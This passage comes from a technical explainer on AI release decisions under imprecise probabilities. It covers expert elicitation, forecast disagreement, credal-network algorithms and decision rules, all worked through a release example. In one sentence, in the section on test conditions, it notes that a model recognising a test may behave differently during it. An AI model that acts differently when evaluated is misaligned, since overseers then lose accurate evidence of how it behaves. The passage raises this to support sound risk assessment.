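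Which prior is worst also depends on the quantity being calculated. Suppose an assessor is 60% sure that a filter fails at most once in 10,000 attempts, and the filter then handles 1,000 attempts without failing. In the worst case, the assessor can be 96% confident that the failure rate is no more than 0.003. The prior that produces this figure gives an expected failure rate of 0.00020, but another prior that fits the signed statement equally well gives 0.00030. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question always errs towards optimism. A decision network uses expected losses, so the analyst has to search for the worst prior for those instead of reusing the one for a confidence claim.

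### Asking experts

When tests can't measure an input, Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate it using IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. The experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasoning.

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the risk model alone, estimates every input and writes down the reasons.
- **Discuss.** The organisers show the group its first estimates and lead a discussion of the largest disagreements. Forecasters with strong track records question the experts' reasoning.
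- **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second estimate in private. Nobody has to change their mind or agree.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates and ask the experts for comments.

In both rounds, experts answer four questions for each estimate. They give, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from settling on a best guess and adding a little on each side.

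Murray and colleagues link the estimates to test results by asking experts about a hypothetical AI model. They choose about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts suppose that it is the hardest one the model can reliably solve, and estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group would then be to succeed at one step of a cyberattack. When a real model arrives, the analyst can use its score to find the matching estimate. A single risk model can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work. The team also tried asking a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts, and its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. But the five roles share the model's blind spots, so the spread between their estimates is a poor guide to how far real experts disagree.

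The fourth question matters when the analyst builds a credal set. If an expert gives a range of 0.05 to 0.15 and is 70% confident in it, the expert sees a 30% chance that the true value lies outside it. The analyst should rescale all the ranges to a common confidence level, such as 90%, before combining them.

Even then, the ranges are likely to be too narrow. In a 1982 study, Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the answer to a factual question. The answer fell outside more than 40% of the time. Forecasts about AI can also be far off. Before the results of the biology trial were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Their predictions were nearly twice the actual rate for the first group and five times the actual rate for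 the second. This error overstated the danger, but the next one could understate it.

### How far AI risk forecasts differ

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Forecasting tournaments had put such probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35%. Part of this gap arises because the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while the best-known tournament required about 800 million deaths.

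Groups still give different probabilities when they share a definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. These medians don't show the differences within each group. They also cover all AI systems over 24 years, so an analyst can't use them for *q*, which concerns one model over two years.

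The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports the widest split. In that project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on the question of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Comparing the groups' track records may not settle such a dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts did equally well. This result gives no reason to drop either group, and accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100.

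### Averaging the experts or keeping the set

Suppose three experts estimate *q* in the release case, and the analyst widens their ranges to 90% intervals. With *p* at 0.08 and *s* at 0.15, the experts' best guesses for *q* lead to different choices.

| Expert | Range for *q* | Best guess | EU(full) | EU(restricted) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.08 | 68 | 55.2 | Full |
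| B | 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.15 | 40 | 51 | Restricted |
| C | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.22 | 12 | 46.8 | Restricted |

The best guesses average 0.15, which is the baseline value and favours restricted release. Keeping the set instead of averaging gives the range for *q* in the release case, 0.05 to 0.30.

Averaging produces a single answer and takes account of how many experts hold each view, but it loses the information that expert A would choose differently. It also produces a probability that neither side believes, and that probability depends on the averaging method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric average of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%.

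Keeping every expert's estimate preserves the disagreement, but it lets the most extreme experts set the bounds. If 19 experts say 1% and one says 30%, the range is 1% to 30%, the same as if they had split evenly. Consulting more experts can widen the range but not narrow it. An analyst who keeps every estimate should also report how many experts are near each end and check whether removing any one of them would change the decision.

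Either method goes wrong if the analyst applies it to each input separately. In the earlier example of a developer and a reviewer, both put the risk from the current model at 0.001, for opposite reasons. Averaging their three inputs one by one gives 0.11 × 0.255 × 0.30, or about 0.008, which is about eight times either person's estimate. Taking the range of each input separately is worse, because the product can then be anything from 0.00002 to 0.05.

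Murray and colleagues avoid this problem. Their simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and computes the result using only that expert's inputs. For the current model this would correctly return 0.001. For the later, more capable model it would return 0.001 half the time and 0.05 the other half, with an average of 0.0255. The full distribution shows the disagreement, but the average alone does not. Murray and colleagues considered methods based on imprecise probability and accepted that these represent ranges of belief cleanly, but did not use them, partly because the computation can be demanding. An analyst can keep a set of results with little extra computation by running the network once for each expert and recording each result.

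### How ranges go wrong

**Anchoring makes ranges too narrow.** People who see a number tend to give estimates close to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and an experiment by Murray and colleagues may show an example. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 estimates, three of which they had falsified, and warned that some might be false. The expert objected to all three, but called the figures for one that they had raised from 50% to 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. That may have been the expert's real view, or seeing 85% may have raised it. Asking experts for estimates before showing them any figures avoids this uncertainty.

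A range can also be too narrow because it measures the wrong thing. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion. It would shrink if more experts took part, even if they disagreed as much as before. An analyst who used it as a range for the risk would ignore most of the uncertainty.

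**Some ranges are too wide to support a decision.** If *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected utility of full release in the release case would run from 100 down to −300, with *p* at its baseline. Conservative Bayesian inference can produce the same problem after a single failure. Strigini and Povyakalo studied an assessor who gives only a probability that the software is free of faults. One failure shows that it has faults, and the assessor has set no limit on how bad it might be, so the worst-case probability that it works next time drops to zero. Salako and Muhammad show that no number of later successes can raise it. They don't regard this as excessive caution, since the assessor has offered no evidence against the worst case. The remedy is to find evidence that the software is reliable but not perfect, for example evidence that supports a probability that the failure rate lies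 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would not help, because the rate could then be so close to zero that the one failure would all but rule out that rate.

**Bounds can contradict each other.** In the release case, *p* is at most 0.20 and *q* at most 0.30, so the probability of serious harm under full release is at most 0.06. If another expert insists that it is at least 0.10, no distribution satisfies all three bounds and the credal set is empty. The experts then have to revise something, and the analyst shouldn't quietly choose for them. A milder fault is a bound that nothing can reach. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, with these ranges:

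- no harm, 0.70 to 0.90;
- minor harm, 0.05 to 0.20;
- serious harm, 0.05 to 0.50.

The first two outcomes have a combined probability of at least 0.75, so the probability of serious harm can't exceed 0.25, and the analyst should lower its upper bound to that value. For outcomes like these, a probability distribution can fit the ranges only if the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds add up to at least 1.

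**Test conditions differ from use.** Every formula for counts assumes that future trials resemble past ones. Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can establish with certainty how it will behave elsewhere, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Poor records can also make the evidence misleading. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The paper shows that if the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, even deliberately cautious use of the log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

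An analyst can include unfamiliar conditions in the upper bound. Suppose a filter blocks all 1,000 test attacks, which gives the upper bound of 0.003, but 1 in 100 attacks in real use is of a kind the testers never tried. If the analyst knows nothing about how the filter handles those, the upper bound for all attacks is 0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.013. That is more than four times the original bound, and another million tests of the old kind would only reduce it to about 0.01.

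## Carrying the ranges through the network

With single-number probabilities, full release had an expected utility of 40 and restricted release 51. When *p*, *q* and *s* are ranges, the analyst has to find a lower and an upper expected utility for each option. The release case is small enough to do by hand. Larger networks need an algorithm, and fast algorithms often give ranges wider than the true ones.

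### One graph, many probability tables

A Bayesian network is like a decision network with only chance nodes. It consists of a graph and one probability table for each node. A credal network has the same kind of graph, but its tables hold credal sets instead of single numbers. Choosing one distribution from each set gives an ordinary Bayesian network, so a credal network represents a family of Bayesian networks with the same arcs. Mauá and Cozman (2020) review the theory in *Thirty years of credal networks*. A decision network with ranges becomes a credal network once the analyst fixes the option.

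A missing arc still means independence, but independence is harder to define for a set of distributions. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 0.1, another gives each of them 0.9, and both treat the events as independent. An equal mixture of their distributions gives each event a probability of 0.5, but gives both events occurring together a probability of 0.41, not the 0.25 that independence would require.

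Credal sets usually include such mixtures, so the events can't be independent under every distribution in the set. The most common solution, strong independence, requires independence only at the extreme points, which are the distributions in the set that aren't mixtures of others. A weaker condition, epistemic irrelevance, requires only that learning about one event doesn't change the probability range for the other.

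Mixtures do not affect the bounds. The expected utility of a mixture lies between those of the distributions in it, so the lowest and highest values occur at extreme points. For yes-or-no events, each extreme point is a corner, which takes one end of every range. The release case has three ranges and therefore 2³ = 8 corners. Hold is worth 0 at all of them.

| *p* | *q* | *s* | EU(full) | EU(restricted) |
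|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **95** | **59.75** |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | **95** | 58 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 70 | 58.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 70 | 48 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | **−200** | 45 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | **−200** | **−60** |

Full release ranges from −200 to 95, and restricted release from −60 to 59.75.

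### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

The formula 60 − 5,000*pqs* is multilinear, meaning it is a straight line in each input when the others are fixed, so its extremes lie at corners. But because it multiplies the inputs, it curves when several change together. The analyst therefore can't directly apply linear programming, a fast standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a formula when neither the formula nor its constraints multiply inputs together.

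Checking every corner works for small networks, but each new range multiplies the number of corners. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (Rocha and Cozman, 2002) describes a simple network in which every variable has three values and every credal set has three extreme points. The network has 3³⁰ combinations of extreme points, about 206 trillion.

No known shortcut works for all networks. Mauá and Cozman report that bounding a probability in a credal network is, in general, NP^PP-complete. The algorithm has to search a huge number of corners, and evaluating even one can be a hard counting problem. In sparsely connected graphs each corner is easy to evaluate, but the search remains hard. The 2U algorithm is a fast exact method for networks in which every event is yes-or-no and at most one route connects any two nodes. If variables can have three or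 more values, the problem is hard even for tree-shaped networks.

These results describe the worst case. A release network with ten ranges for yes-or-no events has 1,024 corners, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

Kikuti and colleagues remove the products of unknowns in decision trees by changing variables. In the release case, let *x* be the probability that the capability is present and full release causes serious harm. The range for *q* then becomes 0.05*p* ≤ *x* ≤ 0.30*p*, and EU(full) becomes 100 − 5,000*x*. No term now multiplies two unknowns, so linear programming gives the exact bounds.

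In their tests, the linear version was quick for trees with up to ten events, while the multilinear version took minutes with five events and often failed to converge. But the linear version can need one unknown for every combination of events, and 30 yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations.

When exact methods are too slow, an analyst can use an outer approximation, a computed range that is guaranteed to contain the true range but may be wider. If the outer range for the difference between two options lies entirely above zero, the first option is better. If it includes zero, the evidence may be weak or the approximation may be too wide, and the range alone doesn't show which.

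An inner approximation contains only values that the algorithm reached, for example by trying many combinations of inputs. It may miss the worst case, so it is dangerous to use as a safety bound. But it can prove that the ranges don't settle which option is better, because this only requires finding two combinations of inputs that lead to different rankings.

### Passing bounds from node to node

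The earliest practical methods for decision networks use outer approximations. In *Interval Influence Diagrams*, Fertig and Breese (1989) store only a lower bound for each probability. The upper bounds follow from these because the probabilities add up to 1.

In their worked example, a node Y has three states with lower bounds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. That leaves 0.3 to distribute, so the first state's probability lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A second node, X, depends on Y. One of X's outcomes has a probability of at least 0.2, 0.2 or 0.1, depending on Y's state. To remove Y and find the lowest probability of that outcome, the algorithm gives the spare 0.3 to the state in which the outcome is least likely:

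0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13.

This bound is exact, but reversing the arc introduces a small error. Given the observed outcome, the stored bounds imply that Y's first state has a probability of at most 0.884, while the true maximum is 0.882. The algorithm gets 0.884 by subtracting the lowest probabilities of the other two states from 1. Those two minimums can't occur together, because one requires a table entry to be 0.2 and the other requires the same entry to be 0.3. The next step starts from these looser bounds, and Fertig and Breese warn that the bounds weaken with each successive step.

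Breese and Fertig (1990), in *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams*, add decisions and ranges for the values. Their algorithm uses interval dominance, which rejects an option if the upper bound on its expected utility is below another option's lower bound. They tried it on a version of the oil-drilling problem in which the prospector can choose no test, a cheap test or a perfect test. They gave the probabilities at three nodes ranges of equal width and compared the results with exact ones, found by solving the network for 1,296 combinations of the ranges' endpoints.

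With ranges 0.01 wide, the decision whether to drill was settled after every test result. At widths of 0.05 and 0.10 it was no longer settled after the result labelled "NS", whichever test produced it, although it remained settled after the other results. The interval method agreed with the exact one on all of this. It did much worse on the earlier decision, which test to buy:

| Width of ranges | Exact expected value | Choices left, exact | Interval method's expected value | Choices left, interval method |
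|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | No test | 40.0 | No test |
| 0.01 | 38.9 to 42.3 | No test | 30.0 to 43.8 | All three |
| 0.05 | 34.5 to 51.5 | No test | 8.0 to 69.4 | All three |
| 0.10 | 29.0 to 63.0 | No test or cheap test | −9.2 to 99.8 | All three |

At a width of 0.01, the probabilities were precise enough to choose a test, but the algorithm made the interval results vague. An analyst who saw only those results would wrongly conclude that the probabilities were too vague to choose one.

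One cause is that, when the method removes a decision node, it takes the lowest of the lower bounds among the surviving options. In the release case all three options survive, so the method would put the value of choosing well between −200 and 95. But the developer can always hold, which is worth 0, so the true range is 0 to 95. Cabañas and colleagues take the highest of the lower bounds instead, which gives the right answer here.

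### Turning the decisions into unknown probabilities

*Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities* (de Campos and Ji, 2008) turns the whole decision network into a credal network, which avoids passing bounds between nodes. Each decision node becomes a chance node whose probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1. Each value node becomes a yes-or-no event whose probability is the utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The best strategy is the choice of probabilities that maximizes the sum of these events' probabilities. Because the maximum lies at an extreme point, the solution can give one option at each decision a probability of 1.

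De Campos and Ji rewrite the products of unknowns so that an integer-programming solver, which handles unknowns restricted to whole numbers, can find the exact answer. On random networks with 70 nodes, 20 of them decisions, this took about two minutes on average, although each network had around 2⁵⁴ possible strategies. With 120 nodes and 35 decisions, the solver usually reached a ten-minute limit before finishing. Its answers on these larger networks were within about 6% of the best possible on average, compared with about 12% for a faster method. They also prove that choosing a strategy is in the same complexity class as bounding a probability in a credal network, so their translation does not move the problem into a harder class.

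The same translation works when the chance nodes have ranges, but a single maximization then runs over the uncertain probabilities as well as the decisions. It therefore finds the option that does best under the most favourable assumptions. In the release case it would return 95, for full release, with *p* and *q* at their lowest values. To find the lower expected utilities, the analyst has to fix each option in turn and minimize over the probabilities.

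### A linear program at each step

Cabañas and colleagues return to removing one node at a time, but they do each removal of a chance node with a linear program. Their example is the oil-drilling problem with ranges 0.05 wide. The site is empty with a probability of 0.475 to 0.525, wet with 0.285 to 0.335, and soaking with 0.190 to 0.240. The probability of a closed seismic pattern is at most 0.145 at an empty site, 0.335 at a wet one and 0.525 at a soaking one. To find the highest overall probability of a closed pattern, the program has to

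maximize 0.145 × P(empty) + 0.335 × P(wet) + 0.525 × P(soaking),

with each probability inside its range and all three adding up to 1.

The lower ends of the three ranges add up to 0.95, so the program has 0.05 to distribute. It gives all of this to "soaking", which has the largest multiplier:

0.145 × 0.475 + 0.335 × 0.285 + 0.525 × 0.240 = 0.290.

The simpler method of multiplying the upper ends and adding the results gives 0.314, but no probability distribution can reach that figure because the upper ends add up to 1.10. The corresponding lower bound is 0.221, and the original numbers gave 0.24.

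The programs leave some slack. Cabañas and colleagues put the expected return from drilling after a closed pattern between 60.8 and 108.4 when the payoffs can also vary by 5 in either direction, compared with 87.5 when using single numbers. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is slightly too low because their method treats the product of two probabilities as a single unknown and only partly enforces the rule that the site probabilities add up to 1. A return of 60.8 requires site probabilities of 0.525, 0.335 and 0.190, which add up to 1.05. If they add up to exactly 1, the lowest possible return is 61.8.

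In this example the error does not change the best choice after any pattern, which is the same as with single numbers. Without a test, drilling returns between 4.0 and 41.6 and not drilling returns between −5 and 5. These ranges overlap, so it is no longer settled whether to drill.

Cabañas and colleagues compared four algorithms on nine networks that model real decisions, including the treatment of appendicitis and jaundice. They replaced the networks' original numbers with ranges of increasing width.

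| Algorithm | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Variable elimination with linear programs | Among the narrowest ranges on all nine networks | Slower, especially when a node has many states |
| Arc reversal with linear programs | Among the narrowest ranges on all nine networks | Slower still on large networks |
| Variable elimination without linear programs | Generally inaccurate | About twice as long as with single numbers |
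| Fertig and Breese's arc reversal | Much wider ranges on two networks with many decisions | About twice as long as with single numbers |

They recommend variable elimination without linear programs only when running time is severely limited, and a release decision can normally wait for the slower calculation. Their comparison shows which algorithm gives the narrowest ranges, but not how close those ranges are to the exact ones.

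### Bounding the difference between options

As the example of releasing a month later showed, two options' ranges can overlap even when one option is always better. In the release case, subtracting the range for full release from the range for restricted release gives a difference between −60 − 95 = −155 and 59.75 + 200 = 259.75, but neither limit is possible because each uses different values of *p* for the two options.

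The options share *p* and *q*, so the analyst should subtract the formulas before looking for the extremes:

EU(restricted) − EU(full) = (60 − 5,000*pqs*) − (100 − 5,000*pq*) = 5,000*pq*(1 − *s*) − 40.

This is lowest when *p* and *q* are lowest and *s* is highest: 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.60 − 40 = −37. It is highest when *p* and *q* are highest and *s* is lowest: 5,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.95 − 40 = 245.

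A subtler mistake is to share *p* but not *q*. The table for "serious harm" has a separate row for each release option, and an analyst might give each row its own range. Let *r* be the probability of serious harm under restricted release if the capability is present. Since *r* equals *q* × *s*, it lies between 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. If *q* and *r* vary separately, the difference becomes 5,000*p*(*q* − *r*) − 40. With *p* at 0.20, its extremes are

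1,000 × (0.05 − 0.12) − 40 = −110, and 1,000 × (0.30 − 0.0025) − 40 = 257.5.

At the lower extreme, restricted release is more than twice as likely to cause harm as full release. That contradicts the judgement that *s* is at most 0.40.

| How the analyst compares restricted with full release | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts one option's range from the other's | −155 | 259.75 |
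| Shares *p* but varies the two harm probabilities separately | −110 | 257.5 |
| Shares both *p* and *q* | −37 | 245 |

Many algorithms make the second mistake by default because they treat every row of every table as varying independently. Mauá and Cozman call networks with this independence "separately specified", and they are the most common kind in the research literature.

In the release case, none of the three calculations shows which option is better, but using the wrong one matters if one value changes. Suppose the selected partners could deliver nearly all of the benefits, so that full release is worth 62 before harm instead of 100, while restricted release is still worth 60. The difference is now 5,000*pq*(1 − *s*) − 2, which is never less than 1, so restricted release is better at every combination of inputs. Yet the options' own ranges, −238 to 57 for full release and −60 to 59.75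 for restricted release, overlap almost completely, and varying the two harm probabilities separately gives a difference as low as −72. An analyst who used either shortcut would keep full release on the list and might pay for more tests, even though the evidence already shows that restricted release is better.

The analyst should therefore bound the difference between each pair of options, giving every shared input the same value for both. Kikuti and colleagues give an algorithm that does this with at most *n*² − *n* optimizations for *n* options, or at most six for three options. In the release case, hold is always worth 0, so subtracting it from full or restricted release leaves that option's own range. All three differences can be positive or negative, so no option beats another for every probability in the ranges, and the developer needs a decision rule to choose.

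Their examples show how much sharing a probability can matter when there are several decisions. In one decision tree, the same unknown probability appears in eight places, and the decision maker has 12 strategies. Only three strategies are best under at least one possible value if the probability is the same everywhere, compared with 11 if it can differ from place to place.

In another tree, four strategies have overlapping ranges, even though two of them are worse than another strategy at every possible probability. An algorithm that works backwards through the tree and keeps only a range for each later decision can't detect this, because it discards the link between each probability and the value it produced.

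Ignoring a shared input can only widen the range for a difference, so it never leads the analyst to reject an option that might be best. This is another outer approximation, but the analyst can often avoid it easily by writing out the formula for the difference.

### What current software can do

*CREMA* (Huber, Cabañas and colleagues, 2020) presents a Java library for credal networks, with exact methods for small or sparse networks and approximate methods for large or dense ones. The contents list of its documentation includes credal and Bayesian networks but not decision networks. *CREPO* (2021) is an open collection of test problems for comparing credal network algorithms.

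The Python package pyAgrum supports decision networks and credal networks, but as separate types of model. An analyst can build a credal network from two Bayesian networks, one with the lower probabilities and one with the upper, or from counts of observed events. pyAgrum's *Credal Networks*, a tutorial whose examples ran in August 2026, demonstrates two approximate methods. Monte Carlo sampling tries random combinations of probabilities, so the ranges it finds lie within the true ranges and can miss the worst case. Loopy propagation passes ranges around the network until they stop changing. Its results are often accurate, but their accuracy isn't guaranteed.

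In the tutorial, the two methods nearly agree until the user enters evidence, after which their results differ. A developer who wants to know the risk after a particular test result would enter that result as evidence, so the earlier agreement offers little reassurance.

Cabañas and colleagues released their Java code for decision networks with ranges. The code compares the options' separate ranges, so it can fail to rule out an option that is worse than another at every combination of inputs.

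One way an analyst can get round these limits in a small network is to write a short script that runs ordinary decision-network software once for each corner and records the differences between the options. The release case needs eight runs, but a network with 20 ranges would need about a million. The script has to change *q* in both rows of the harm table at once.

For a larger network, the analyst can use any credal-network program to bound the difference in utility. Mauá and Cozman describe a method by Gregory Cooper that adds a yes-or-no node to the network and rescales utilities into the probability of a "yes", so that bounding this probability also bounds the expected utility. The same method works for a difference in utility.

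In the release case, the added event is "full release would cause serious harm that the restrictions would prevent". The analyst builds it from three separate chance nodes:

- whether the model has the dangerous capability, with probability *p*;
- whether full release would cause serious harm, with probability *q* if the capability is present;
- whether the restrictions would fail to prevent that harm, with probability *s*.

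Each input now appears in only one table, so a program that varies every row separately still uses the same *p* and *q* for both options. The probability of the added event is *pq*(1 − *s*), and an exact program would calculate bounds of 0.0006 and 0.057 for it. Multiplying these bounds by 5,000 and subtracting 40 gives −37 and 245 again.

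## Choosing when the ranges leave several options open

No option in the release case beats another across the whole credal set, so the developer needs a decision rule. Some rules pick a single option unless there is a tie. Others keep every option the evidence does not rule out, which may be all of them. Kikuti and colleagues call the two groups "indecision-resistant" and "indecision-prone".

### Seven rules

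Let *K* be the credal set, *a* the option under examination and *b* any option on the list. Four rules give each option a score and pick the best one:

- Gamma-maximin picks the highest lower EU(*a*).
- Gamma-maximax picks the highest upper EU(*a*).
- The weighted rule picks the highest *w* × lower EU(*a*) + (1 − *w*) × upper EU(*a*), where *w* runs from 0 to 1 and expresses caution.
- Minimax regret picks the lowest value of: max over *P* in *K* of [max over *b* of EU_P(*b*) − EU_P(*a*)].

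The expression in square brackets is the regret, the amount by which *a* falls short of the best option if *P* is the right distribution. The other three rules keep *a* if it passes a test:

- Interval dominance: upper EU(*a*) ≥ lower EU(*b*) for every *b*.
- Maximality: for every *b*, there is a *P* in *K* with EU_P(*a*) ≥ EU_P(*b*).
- E-admissibility: there is a *P* in *K* with EU_P(*a*) ≥ EU_P(*b*) for every *b*.

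Maximality requires option *a* to do at least as well as each rival under some distribution, which can be different for each rival. E-admissibility differs only in requiring the same distribution for all rivals.

If *K* contains only one distribution, all seven rules amount to maximizing expected utility. If it contains more than one, the rules violate different conditions of the standard theory. Maximality and E-admissibility violate completeness, which requires every pair of options to be ranked. Gamma-maximin satisfies completeness but violates independence, which requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out which weaker conditions lead to Gamma-maximin, which economists call maxmin expected utility.

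### Six bets on one coin

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares most of these rules using a choice among six gambles on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. The last column adds regret, which Troffaes does not discuss.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lower EU | Upper EU | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
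| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | **2.88** | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | **2.35** | 2.35 | **0.53** |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

Gamma-maximin and minimax regret both pick gamble 5, which returns 2.35 whatever happens. Gamma-maximax picks gamble 2, and the weighted rule with *w* at 0.5 picks gamble 3.

Interval dominance rejects only gamble 4, whose upper expected utility of 2.30 is below the 2.35 that gamble 5 guarantees. Maximality also rejects gamble 6, because gamble 1's expected utility is at least 0.02 higher at every probability of heads in the range, even though the two gambles' expected utility ranges overlap widely.

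E-admissibility also rejects gamble 5, because it is never the best option. Gamble 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 0.40, gamble 3 is best between 0.40 and 0.67, and gamble 1 is best above 0.67. Maximality keeps gamble 5 because no single gamble beats it across the whole range. Gamble 3 is worse than gamble 5 when the probability of heads is below 0.35, and gamble 2 is worse when it is above about 0.41.

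These results follow a general pattern:

- Every Gamma-maximax choice is E-admissible.
- Every E-admissible option is maximal.
- Every Gamma-maximin choice is maximal.
- Every maximal option survives interval dominance.

Minimax regret and the weighted rule also pick only maximal options. If *b* beats *a* under every distribution, then *b* has better bounds and a smaller maximum regret. Interval dominance is therefore a safe first filter, since any option it rejects would fail the stricter tests too. It requires computing only 2*n* bounds for *n* options.

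The coin example also shows that running the network only at the corners of the ranges can miss E-admissible options. Gamble 2 is best at a probability of 0.28 and gamble 1 is best at 0.70. Gamble 3 is best only in between, so checking just the two ends would wrongly reject it. Corners are enough for calculating bounds, differences and regrets, but a test of E-admissibility has to search inside the ranges as well.

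### The rules applied to the release case

All three options in the release case pass all three tests. Full release is best when *p* and *q* are at their lowest, restricted release is best at the baseline, and hold is best when *p*, *q* and *s* are all at their highest. Each option is therefore E-admissible, which means it is also maximal and is not ruled out by interval dominance.

The scoring rules do pick an option, but they disagree.

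| Option | Lower EU | Upper EU | Largest regret | Where the largest regret occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −200 | **95** | 245 | *p* and *q* highest, *s* lowest: restricted release is worth 45 |
| Restricted release | −60 | 59.75 | **60** | *p*, *q* and *s* all highest: hold is worth 0 |
| Hold | **0** | 0 | 95 | *p* and *q* lowest: full release is worth 95 |

Gamma-maximin favors holding the release, Gamma-maximax favors full release, and minimax regret favors restricted release, so a developer could defend any of the three options by citing a published rule.

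The weighted rule can select any of the three options, depending on the weight *w* it puts on the lower bound, which increases with caution. Full release scores 95 − 295*w*, restricted release scores 59.75 − 119.75*w*, and hold scores 0. Full release is best while *w* is below 0.20, restricted release is best from there to just under 0.50, and hold is best above that. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, call *w* the caution parameter and trace this kind of compromise to Leonid Hurwicz and Daniel Ellsberg. At *w* = 0.5, hold is best by only 0.125, so the developer would need a better reason for choosing that value than that it weights both bounds equally.

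### Weaknesses of the scoring rules

Gamma-maximin can pick an option that is not best under any distribution, as it does with gamble 5. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a simpler case in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Option *f* pays 1 if an event happens, *g* pays 1 if it does not, and *h* pays 0.4 either way. The event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Gamma-maximin picks *h* because the lowest expected utility is 0.25 for both *f* and *g*. But whatever the probability, either *f* or *g* has an expected utility of at least 0.5.

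Tossing a fair coin to choose between *f* and *g* has an expected value of exactly 0.5 at every probability, so it beats *h*. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that if the credal set includes its end points, every option that is never best loses to some random mixture of the E-admissible options. On Troffaes's coin, choosing gamble 2 with probability 0.2 and gamble 3 with probability 0.8 returns 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails, which beats the 2.35 of gamble 5. A developer is unlikely to let a random draw decide whether to release a model, so this proof may be little help in practice.

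The same three options show how Gamma-maximin violates independence. It ranks *h* (0.4) above *f* (0.25). If a fair coin decides whether the person gets *g* instead, the order reverses, because *g* yields a gain exactly when *f* does not and so hedges *f* but not *h*. The mixture of *f* and *g* is worth 0.5 for certain, while the mixture of *h* and *g* has a lower expected utility of 0.325.

In the release case, hold is best under some distributions, so Gamma-maximin avoids this mistake. But it chooses hold because of a single corner, where *p*, *q* and *s* are all highest and restricted release has a lower expected utility than hold. Restricted release has a positive expected utility at the other seven corners. If a single expert supplied the upper end of one range, that expert's estimate alone may have determined the decision.

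Minimax regret is less sensitive to one bad combination of probabilities because it also counts the benefits a cautious developer gives up. But its choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody intends to take. Suppose a regulator prohibits full release. The largest regret from holding drops from 95 to 59.75, because the best alternative is now restricted release. The largest regret from restricted release stays at 60, so the rule switches from restricted release to holding, even though the developer had not planned on full release and has learned nothing new about the risks of restricted release.

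This gives developers a way to manipulate the result. Adding a reckless option with a large possible benefit makes hold look worse and can make the rule choose a middle option. Anyone who uses minimax regret should therefore fix the list of options first and report whether the answer changes when an option is removed. Under E-admissibility, removing one option never rules out another, because an option that was best on the longer list under some distribution is still best under that distribution on the shorter one.

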